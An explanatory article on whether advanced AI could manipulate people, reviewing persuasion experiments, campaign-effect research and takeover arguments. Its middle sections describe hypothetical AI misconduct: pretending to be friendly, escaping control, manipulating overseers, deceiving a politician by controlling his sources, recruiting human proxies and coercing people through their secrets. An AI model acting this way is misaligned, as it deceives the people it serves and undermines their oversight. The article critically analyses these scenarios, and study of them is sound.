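# AI persuasion and manipulation: whether an advanced AI could exploit human psychology, and what is known about algorithms and opinion

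## What persuasion and manipulation are, and how their effects are measured

AI persuasion is the effect that artificial intelligence systems have on what people believe, want or do. The subject includes chatbots that argue for a policy or ask for a donation, and software that decides which posts and videos a person sees. Researchers ask whether an advanced AI could exploit human psychology well enough to talk people into almost anything, and whether the algorithms behind social media feeds, video sites and search engines have already changed what people think.

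AI persuasion and the effect of algorithms on opinion belong together because both raise the question of how far a machine that predicts people can change them. A feed depends on predictions of what a user will click. A chatbot depends on predictions of text, and developers can add predictions of which reply will influence the user. Good prediction does not guarantee much influence, just as an accurate forecast does not change the weather. Evidence is therefore needed to establish the size of the influence, and that evidence is hard to interpret without some agreement on what counts as influence and how to measure it.

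### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Suppose a woman wants her elderly father to stop driving at night. She shows him his last eye test result and points out that the bus stops outside his door. He can check both claims, weigh them and still decide to keep driving. If she adds that she lies awake worrying about him, and this is true, she is still persuading him, because an appeal to feeling can be as open to inspection as an eye test.

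Now suppose she falsely tells him that the neighbours have complained. Or suppose she knows that he dreads becoming a burden, and plays on that fear until he cannot think about the car without shame. Both are manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or by bypassing their judgement, for example by exploiting a bias, a fear or loneliness.

Finally, suppose she owns the flat he lives in and tells him he will have to move out if he drives after dark again. His judgement is unimpaired and he knows exactly what she is doing. This is coercion, because she has threatened a consequence so severe that nobody could reasonably expect him to refuse. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes coercion as overt and manipulation as relying on covert tactics.

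Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and call the benign kind "rational persuasion". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it affects how to read a headline, because a study of AI "persuasion" may count rational persuasion, manipulation or both. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a case that is harder to classify, in which someone argues in rational form from false reasons. For example, if a chatbot offers twenty statistics and six are wrong, listeners could check them, but few will.

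### What philosophers disagree about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms (a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, attention should go to what is relevant). In his account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these norms, as Iago does with Othello. The third treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient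 who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will otherwise be upset.

These accounts differ on whether a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is being manipulative. Most people would say so, but only the pressure account clearly covers the nagging, because nothing about it is hidden and the parent comes away with no false belief. The accounts also differ on a surgeon's choice of words. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first phrase for its effect says nothing untrue and applies no pressure, but influences the patient in a way the patient probably does not notice. That fits the hidden-influence account. Whether it is also trickery depends on whether one thinks the patient is focusing on the wrong thing.

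One defence of the surgeon is that some wording is unavoidable, just as a feed has to put something at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but are still not entitled to shove a rival out of the door.

Philosophers have tried to give a single account of the different cases of manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) defined it as either deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but does not explain what the two halves have in common. Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and treats manipulation as a matter of resemblance to clear examples. The definition given above, deceit or getting round someone's judgement, also combines two alternatives, and nagging is a borderline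 case.

For machines, the most important dispute is about intent. An algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones bring users back might settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had written them for that purpose. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, or that it does and the algorithm therefore cannot manipulate. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by carelessness, as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that there is no consensus on how to combine them. A definition based on how the influence works, rather than what anyone meant by it, at least lets us ask whether software manipulates people.

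### What recommender systems and chatbots do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. When someone opens an app, the software typically gathers candidate items, estimates how likely the user is to click on each one or watch it to the end, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that record to make later estimates. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how companies often optimise such systems for a particular metric, such as time spent on the service. These metrics are usually called engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. The software doesn't write messages, so any effect it has on opinion comes from what it shows and what it leaves out.

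A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's chatbots, generates text by predicting one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on existing text, then train it further in a stage called post-training, partly on human judgements about which replies are better. Whoever deploys a chatbot can also give it standing instructions, which is how researchers get one to argue for a particular policy.

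A chatbot can choose its replies much as a recommender chooses videos, but using predicted belief change instead of predicted watch time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most.

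### How an influence experiment works

People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would reveal little about the chatbot's effect. Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning who has the conversation. With enough participants, the groups then resemble each other in everything else. Studies of feeds can use the same design by randomly choosing whose feeds the software re-orders.

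Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed the standard sequence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on three items, each scored from 0 to 100. A web platform then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, participants answered the same three items again.

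The control group is needed because people's answers can change without any persuasion. Someone who has just thought about a question may answer differently the second time, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. In a passive control, people answer twice and do nothing relevant in between. An active control gives them a comparable activity unrelated to the question, which here was chatting with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This lets researchers separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of simply having a pleasant conversation with a machine.

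The size of a measured effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points relative to a group that had no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Akbulut and colleagues set an even harder test, because their control group read information cards slanted towards one side. A chatbot that moved people exactly as much as the cards would show no effect in this design, so a null result would not prove that people's opinions did not change.

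Participants repeat their ratings in a follow-up, after one month in the 2025 experiments and after five to ten months for the policy questions in the 2026 ones. Drop-outs can bias the results at every stage, since people who leave may differ from people who stay. In two of the four 2026 studies, more participants dropped out of the groups with human persuaders than out of the AI and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the AI was still more persuasive than the humans.

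### How to read an effect

Most of these studies report an effect in percentage points (pp), which is the average agreement among people who received the persuasion minus the average agreement in the control group, on the 0–100 scale. If both groups start at 40, and the persuasion group ends at 50 while the control group ends at 42, the effect is 8 pp.

An average does not show who moved. If 100 people all start at 40, mildly against a proposal, and their average rises to 50, everyone may have moved 10 points, or some may have moved much further while the rest did not move at all.

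| What the 100 people do | Average afterwards | Supporters afterwards (above 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All move from 40 to 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 move from 40 to 90, 80 stay at 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 rise from 40 to 70, 40 fall from 40 to 20 | 50 | 60 |

In the first row, everyone's views have softened, but nobody has changed sides. In the last row, the persuader has won 60 supporters and made 40 opponents more opposed, but neither change is visible in the average.

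It helps when a study also counts how many people switch sides. Among participants who initially opposed their assigned proposal, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Some of the 48% would have switched anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is the safer figure. Starting positions also matter, because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only ten points. In the 2025 experiments, the average persuasive condition shifted opinion by 9.4 pp overall and by 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed.

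A percentage increase in a persuasive effect is easily confused with an increase in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that chatbots told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than chatbots told only to persuade, a rise from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between groups by the spread of the answers. A difference of 10 points on a 0–100 scale with a spread of 25 is 0.4 SD, as is a difference of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale with a spread of 1.5. Akbulut and colleagues use odds ratios instead. If 20 in 100 control participants change sides, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 in 100 do so after a chat, the odds are about 0.5, so the odds ratio is about 2, even though only 1.65 times as many people change sides.

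### Attitudes, behaviour and elections

Participants can change how they rate an attitude on a scale without giving anything up, so behaviour is a stricter test. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition, and whether they would give part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic group that, unknown to them, the researchers had invented. The petition always matched the opinion that the participant had ended up with, so a signature measured how committed they were to that opinion more than whether they had been converted to it. In the last of the 2026 studies, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

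An election result is a further step removed from what a survey experiment measures. Suppose a campaign in a constituency of 100,000 voters gets 2,000 people to complete a conversation with its chatbot, and one in twenty of them switches from the rival candidate to the campaign's and sticks with that choice until polling day. Those 100 switches change the gap between the candidates by 200 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate, because each one subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. This would decide only a very close race, and a rival with an equally good chatbot might cancel it. The calculation requires the number of people reached, the share who switch, the rate at which the effect fades and the strength of the opposition, and a survey experiment supplies at most two of these.

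### Three views of how far it can go

On the strong-persuasion view, a sufficiently capable AI could persuade almost anyone it needed to, including hostile people. This AI is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. On the limited-persuasion view, human resistance, scarce attention and competing messages keep any persuader's effect small. On the optimisation view, systems trained on engagement or approval can learn to change people without anyone intending it.

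The same experiment can test some of these views much better than others. The test case for the strong-persuasion view is the most hostile listener, and an average over paid volunteers is weak evidence about that person. The limited-persuasion view relies on people's inattention in ordinary life, which such an average leaves out. The optimisation view concerns systems that nobody has told to persuade, so an experiment with a chatbot told to argue for a policy hardly tests it.

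## The case that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone

The strong-persuasion view concerns a system that nobody has built, so its supporters cannot test it directly. They start from what people can already do to each other with words, and ask how much further a more capable mind could go. Their arguments come from books, a research organisation's blog and several forum essays, and most of them fit this pattern:

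1. Persuasion is a cognitive skill. A persuader works out what someone believes, wants and fears, then chooses what to say and when to say it.
2. People differ greatly in this skill, and nothing shows that the best human persuader is the best possible one.
3. An AI could learn from millions of conversations, build a model of each hearer, run many copies of itself, stick to a consistent plan and shape what the hearer sees elsewhere.
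4. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore be more persuasive than any human.
5. It could therefore win over almost anyone it needed to, including people who are hostile to it.

The fifth claim is about hearers, while the first four are about persuaders, so it does not follow from them without further argument. A superintelligence could be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade many people.

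### Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Even an AI that started without strong social skills might be able to build them if it were good at research.

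By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower in an area only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation in that area. A persuasion superpower would require it to outdo all advertising agencies, political parties and churches combined, along with any AI systems they use. Being able to out-argue any single human would not be enough. The AI could also lose its superpower if its rivals caught up, even if its own abilities had not declined.

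This definition doesn't specify how many people would give in, and Bostrom's takeover scenario doesn't require everyone to. In it, an AI improves itself, makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it has to before it acts openly. Until then, it mainly needs to manipulate the people in charge into not intervening, which is a much smaller task than persuading the public.

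### How much room there is above the best human

Persuasion depends only partly on intelligence. Burtell and Woodside draw on a classic account by Hovland and colleagues, in which success depends on who the speaker is and how trustworthy they seem, what the message says, and the audience's predispositions. A more intelligent AI could keep improving the message, but intelligence can't make it a member of the listener's family or give it first-hand experience of a restaurant it recommends. Burtell and Woodside add that an AI has no body language to inspire trust, and that people often distrust new technologies. They also consider it an open question whether people conform to a machine in a private chat as they do to other people.

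An AI could get around some of this by generating voices and video, or by persuading a charismatic person to speak for it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, suggests both.

Another commenter there argues that AI may not have much room to improve on the best human persuaders. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, so evolution has had plenty of time to improve the skill. Advanced mathematics hasn't been under comparable selection, so the commenter guesses that AI will surpass people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

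Evolution has already shaped human persuasion, which is a reason to expect less room for AI to improve on it, but hardly a reason to expect none. Evolution worked mainly on face-to-face talk between people who knew each other, and each human persuader has only one lifetime to practice. Persuading strangers by text is a different task, and AI has already beaten expert humans at it in experiments with 6,923 people. Clark (2026) calls this result definitive in *Import AI 462*. At least in text, the best human persuaders do not seem to be the upper limit.

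### What an AI could learn from millions of conversations

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, explains how an AI might become more persuasive than humans. He compares some persuasive strategies to a complex engine design. They might work very well, but only after someone has refined them for a particular kind of target. No human has enough conversations to do that, but an AI might.

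A rough calculation shows how big this advantage could be. Suppose one opening line persuades 10% of people and a reworded version persuades 11%. To have a good chance of telling which is better, a persuader would need to try each on about 15,000 people. That would take six years for a canvasser who has 20 conversations a day, 250 days a year, but less than an hour for a chatbot that has a million conversations a day. If the chatbot found ten improvements of this size and they all compounded, its success rate would rise from 10% to about 26%, though in practice some of the improvements would probably overlap.

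Kokotajlo imagines a tool that has learned a sequence of moves for one demographic group. It gets people to consider and reject the idea that we live in a computer simulation, then challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness, which flusters 90% of them. It then makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject. A week later, half of the flustered people go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with a baseline of 10%. Even with these invented numbers, the tool fails with most of its targets, since half of 90% is 45%.

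The essay describes six kinds of persuasion tool:

- **Analyzers** test messages and target them at particular audiences, as political campaigns already do (although the measured effects of campaigns tend to be small).
- **Feeders** choose what news and information people see.
- **Chatbots** talk to the target directly.
- **Coaches** read a user's past conversations with the target and suggest what to say next. A coach could be useful even if it were too clumsy to hold the conversation itself.
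- **Drugs** might make people more suggestible, especially in combination with a coach or chatbot.
- **The "Imperius curse"**, named after a spell in the Harry Potter books, is a message that makes its target agree to a request or even change sides.

Kokotajlo presumes that an Imperius curse wouldn't work on humans. It might work on an AI, because an attacker could steal a copy and experiment on it until something succeeded. An attacker can't reset a person and try thousands of other approaches. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes simulating the person accurately and testing the arguments on the simulation instead. Whether that would work depends largely on how closely an AI could model an individual from the data it has. A model that predicts which advert someone will click may be useless for predicting whether they will betray a friend.

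Learning by trial and error also requires visible results. A chatbot can quickly learn which wording gets people to join a mailing list, because many people join and the software records it. It can't learn how to make a general disobey orders in the same way, because there are very few examples to learn from and one failed attempt might prevent any others.

An AI also has some advantages that it doesn't need to learn. Burtell and Woodside point out that it never gets tired or impatient, so it can keep talking for as long as the other person is willing. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them for months, but an AI could check in as often as works best. An AI could also address millions of people at once, so opinion could shift without an idea first spreading from person to person. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines became more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans,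 people's beliefs might come to depend on the small group who run the machines, or on whatever the machines have an incentive to promote.

Kokotajlo himself doubts that persuasion tools will improve massively or suddenly. He expects them to improve gradually, as will defences against them, and to make public debate worse rather than cause mass insanity. But he thinks small gains matter. If a message would otherwise reach the same number of people in each round of sharing, a version that spreads 10% better each round will be reaching nearly seven times as many people after 20 rounds. This is a good reason to worry about what happens to a society's beliefs, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI could persuade a particular person who is determined to resist.

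### From "better than any human" to "able to persuade anyone"

Some definitions of advanced AI include being better than people at persuasion. Nate Soares, in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, defines superintelligence as AI that is "better than the best human at every mental task", which would include persuasion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines powerful AI similarly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects it to be more skilled than the most capable people at tasks that include giving directions to humans. These definitions do not establish how easily people would give in to such a system.

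In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program. We can predict that we would lose, though not which moves would beat us. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might find an argument that would persuade someone to do something, even if that person can't imagine one.

However, extra intelligence is not equally useful in every game. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows a few simple rules can draw against a perfect player. A chess player also has to stay at the board, whereas someone listening to a persuader can hang up, ask a friend or sleep on it, and can decide beforehand not to listen. The share of people a persuader wins over is the share who listen multiplied by the share of listeners who give in. If 80 people in 100 hang up at once, even a perfect persuader can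 win over only the other 20. A more skilful persuader might keep more people on the line, but it cannot persuade those who never pick up.

The same problem affects one of the more impressive examples in Burtell and Woodside's paper. Meta built an AI called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances in private conversations. Cicero predicted what each player intended and tailored its messages accordingly. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who only found out afterwards that it was an AI. This shows that an AI can combine a model of its listeners with a plan. But refusing to talk is a poor strategy in Diplomacy because players need allies, while in ordinary life it often works well.

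The evidence from outside games is even weaker. In 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI in two text-chat role-plays and apparently talked both human gatekeepers into releasing it, but the transcripts are secret and the players selected themselves.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more general objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them. The analogy may be too reassuring about persuasion in particular, since an AI could speak to us in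 our own language, while elephants and mice share none.

Defenders of the strong-persuasion view can also reply that an AI that only wants people to act doesn't need to change their convictions. A commenter on *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, argues that an AI could discover each person's secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. This might well work on people whom no argument could persuade. But threatening to reveal a secret is coercion, and exploiting a fear is manipulation, so this is a broader claim than one about persuasion. Threats, unlike good arguments, also give the victim a reason to call the police.

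Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require an AI that can persuade everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, recounts a scenario in which a superintelligence releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for a cure. They present this as only one of many ways the smartest entity around might win. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if persuasion turned out to be weak, so their argument does little to establish how strong persuasion is. According to Lawfare, one question the book has not settled is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

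### A persuader that controls the setting

It is harder to walk away from an adviser who is usually right than from a stranger who wants something. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, argues that the situation we should worry about is an AI in the adviser's position.

The essay imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The politician trusts the AI, which once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill. The politician dismissed them, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the following month, other sources seem to agree. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report criticizes his foreign policy record, and constituents write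 in to demand action on an issue he had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's defense, the AI provides the weakest it can find. The politician has consulted several sources, as a careful person should, but all of them can be traced in some way to the same AI.

If the politician stopped using the AI, rivals who trust theirs would work faster. According to the essay, people therefore have a strong incentive to believe whatever the AI says, because it is so useful in general. The AI may not need to lie much if it can persuade people by choosing which true things to mention.

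This answers part of the objection about walking away, but it relies on some large assumptions. The AIs in the story already outperform people at all remote work, and the essay deliberately considers a pessimistic case, in which developers struggle to correct an AI's aims and different AIs may collude. A rival AI might otherwise expose the plot, although the essay suggests that the politician could react by trusting neither AI or by dismissing the lie as an ordinary mistake. As evidence that governments are adopting AI quickly, the essay cites the January 2026 announcement that the Pentagon would add the chatbot Grok to its network alongside Google's AI. That shows officials will have access to these systems, but not that they would believe one over a colleague of twenty years.

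The essay also claims less than its title might suggest. It holds that an AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as an adviser's disloyalty, but explicitly does not claim that it could persuade them that 1+1 = 3. Advisers are sometimes disloyal, so the politician has to believe something unlikely but possible. The AI is also limited in how often it can do this, because its influence comes from being nearly always right, and each lie that someone discovers would reduce it.

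The AI in this story succeeds mostly because it controls the politician's briefings, inbox and search for counter-evidence, and very little because it argues well. A human adviser with the same control would be dangerous too. Because the politician cannot properly inspect the evidence, the AI's influence is also manipulation rather than persuasion, as defined earlier. The story is therefore a reason to watch how many of a decision-maker's sources depend on a single system, even if that system is only moderately persuasive.

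### When one hearer is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues, for a different reason, that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough for an AI to take power. Some humans have taken over countries, and the author thinks an AI could do the same by backing a human proxy, or preferably several. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis, dropping proxies who made no progress. The author is answering a friend who thinks power works somewhat like an efficient market, and that societies are harder to hack suddenly than software because they notice strange events, adapt and push back.

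The essay suggests that the first targets would be the heads of AI companies. Their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people, so persuading one of these leaders could be worth more than persuading a whole electorate. The essay cites "AI psychosis", a label for cases where people become delusional during long involvement with a chatbot, as proof that some adults are easy to sway. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases are therefore little evidence of how a sceptical executive would respond, although an AI that can choose its targets could start with someone less sceptical.

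The table shows the effect of having a choice of targets if each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts do not affect each other.

| Chance of winning over any one person | Chance of winning at least one of 20 | Chance of winning all of a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | about 1 in 3 million |
| 30% | 99.9% | about 1 in 400 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 59% |

A persuader that succeeds with only one person in 20 is far from able to persuade almost anyone, but it still has a better-than-even chance of persuading at least one person in a group of 20. If five people must all agree, even a persuader that succeeds with each of them nine times in ten will fail about 40% of the time.

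Real attempts affect each other. Someone who refuses may warn the rest, which is how the friend expects society to fight back, and an AI that gets caught may not be allowed a twentieth try. But someone who says yes can help persuade colleagues who would never have listened to a machine. Rival persuaders also matter. One commenter on the essay expects that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly.

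The historical examples are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon are famous because they succeeded, and the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. Their careers show that a human can gain control of a country, but not how much of their success was due to persuasive skill rather than war, economic collapse or luck. An AI slightly better than Lenin at persuasion might still never gain power if no revolution occurred.

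## The case that persuasion has a low ceiling

According to the limited-persuasion view, people fail to change their minds mostly because of what they already believe and because they give strangers little of their time. If so, a cleverer speaker gains less than one might expect. Supporters of this view can also cite decades of measured attempts at persuasion, which supporters of the strong-persuasion view can't. The main weakness of the argument is that humans made nearly all of those attempts.

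### Open vigilance

The psychological part of the case comes largely from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers. He credits this to "open vigilance", the mental mechanisms people use to decide what to accept from others. The idea goes back to *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, including Mercier. It starts from the problem that people depend heavily on what others tell them, but others may misinform them by accident or on purpose. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, Mercier's page about the book, answers that language could not have evolved if liars could easily exploit listeners. This is presumably because listeners who kept losing out would have done better to stop listening.

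Mercier's earlier review, *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), describes how people compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and means well, and evaluate its arguments. Suppose a chatbot tells a retired nurse that merging two hospitals will shorten waiting times. She remembers that waiting times got longer after the last merger, and she doesn't know who runs the chatbot or what they stand to gain. Unless the argument is very good, she will reject the claim, even if it is true.

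According to Harkness's (2020) review of his book, Mercier thinks people get into trouble more by being too hard to persuade than by trusting too easily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier agreed that the stereotype of people as stubborn is closer to the truth than the stereotype of people as gullible.

However, the theory of open vigilance predicts that people will resist a stranger's slogans but change their minds when given reasons that hold up under scrutiny. An AI that can produce such reasons on any subject within seconds might be quite persuasive. Harkness also notes that, according to Mercier, these instincts developed among people who had known each other for years and could test a claim against their own experience. On a subject the nurse knows nothing about, she would have to rely on the quality of the argument and on whom she trusts, and she might trust the chatbot if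 it had been right about everything else she asked it.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes successful deception rare. The evolutionary argument suggests that our defences were good enough against human liars, but this tells us little about how well they would work against a more skilled deceiver, such as an advanced AI.

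### What election campaigns achieve

Election campaigns provide better evidence than evolutionary reasoning, because they spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can randomize which voters are contacted. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in the United States, and added nine studies of their own. They concluded that contact in the last two months before a general election has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

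Kalla and Broockman's new studies tested door-to-door canvassing, which they expected to have the largest effects of any kind of contact. The canvassing organisation Working America first enrolled voters in online surveys on many topics, so that they would be less likely to connect the questions with the later visit. Canvassers then gave some of these voters a placebo message. They asked the others which issue mattered most to them and argued for a candidate on that issue. Both groups answered another survey afterwards. When Kalla and Broockman pooled the results with earlier studies of personal contact, the effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.50 to 1.66.

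The canvassers were probably not at fault, since the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Kalla and Broockman argue that campaign contact has less effect in general elections because voters have a party label to go by and, by the autumn, have already heard the arguments they care to remember. Primaries and ballot measures lack this label, and campaign contact has clear effects in both.

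The effect of contacting voters also depends on timing. Four studies measured the effect of contact long before a general election and how much of it remained later. Three of them also measured the effect of contact close to election day. The figures are approximate percentage-point changes in support for the candidate.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
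|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| TV advertisements for Rick Perry as governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing for the Senate in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a special election in Washington state | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column differ reliably from zero. Most experiments with AI persuaders ask about policy issues outside an election campaign and measure opinion right after the conversation. Human persuaders also do well under those conditions, so a large effect there does not show that an AI would succeed under the conditions in which canvassers fail.

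Even when the average effect is near zero, some people could change their opinions a lot. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such people in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks during the 2016 US presidential campaign, they randomly assigned members of a representative sample to see either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. They tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

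These effects also varied little. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The largest favourable effect in any single week was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct a published figure of more than 0.5. For voting intentions, Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. An unusually good advertisement could therefore plausibly gain four or five points, but a gain of 20 is very unlikely.

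The people in that experiment had agreed to watch. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead ran a field experiment with digital advertisements, which accumulated over 1.1 million impressions, and measured the ads' effect on the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct. The effect was also small.

Coppock and colleagues compared only broad groups, though, and did not measure personality or interest in politics. Working America found some persuadable groups by canvassing at random early in the 2016 campaign and seeing who responded. It later sent canvassers to similar people, which in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, as Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017). Few campaigns can afford such experiments, which found persuadable groups only in some elections. An AI that held millions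 of conversations could run these experiments much more cheaply, so the objection that averages hide persuadable people is stronger for AI than it was for canvassers.

Tailoring a message to each person has so far looked less promising than finding people who are persuadable. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither customising an AI's message nor letting people interact with the AI had much more effect than one generic message. However, larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for conversation over a written message, so the finding about interaction may not hold generally.

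Coppock and colleagues point out that small effects can also decide close elections. They measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that showed hundreds of thousands, and the effects of many might add up. A campaign that won over even one voter in 800 would gain 2,500 votes by contacting two million people. But such small effects do little to support the strong-persuasion view, because a persuader who wins over one person in 800 would almost certainly fail with a particular official whose approval it needs.

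### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots have become very persuasive in experiments, but he calls this the "easy" part. He thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still, so he expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

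Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) quantify this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in distinguishing between receiving a message and accepting it.

Two experiments tested acceptance. In the first, 5,198 people talked to the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, 0.21 and 0.20 points remained. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer model with ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot did no better than the advertisements, and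 on one of the two measures it did slightly worse.

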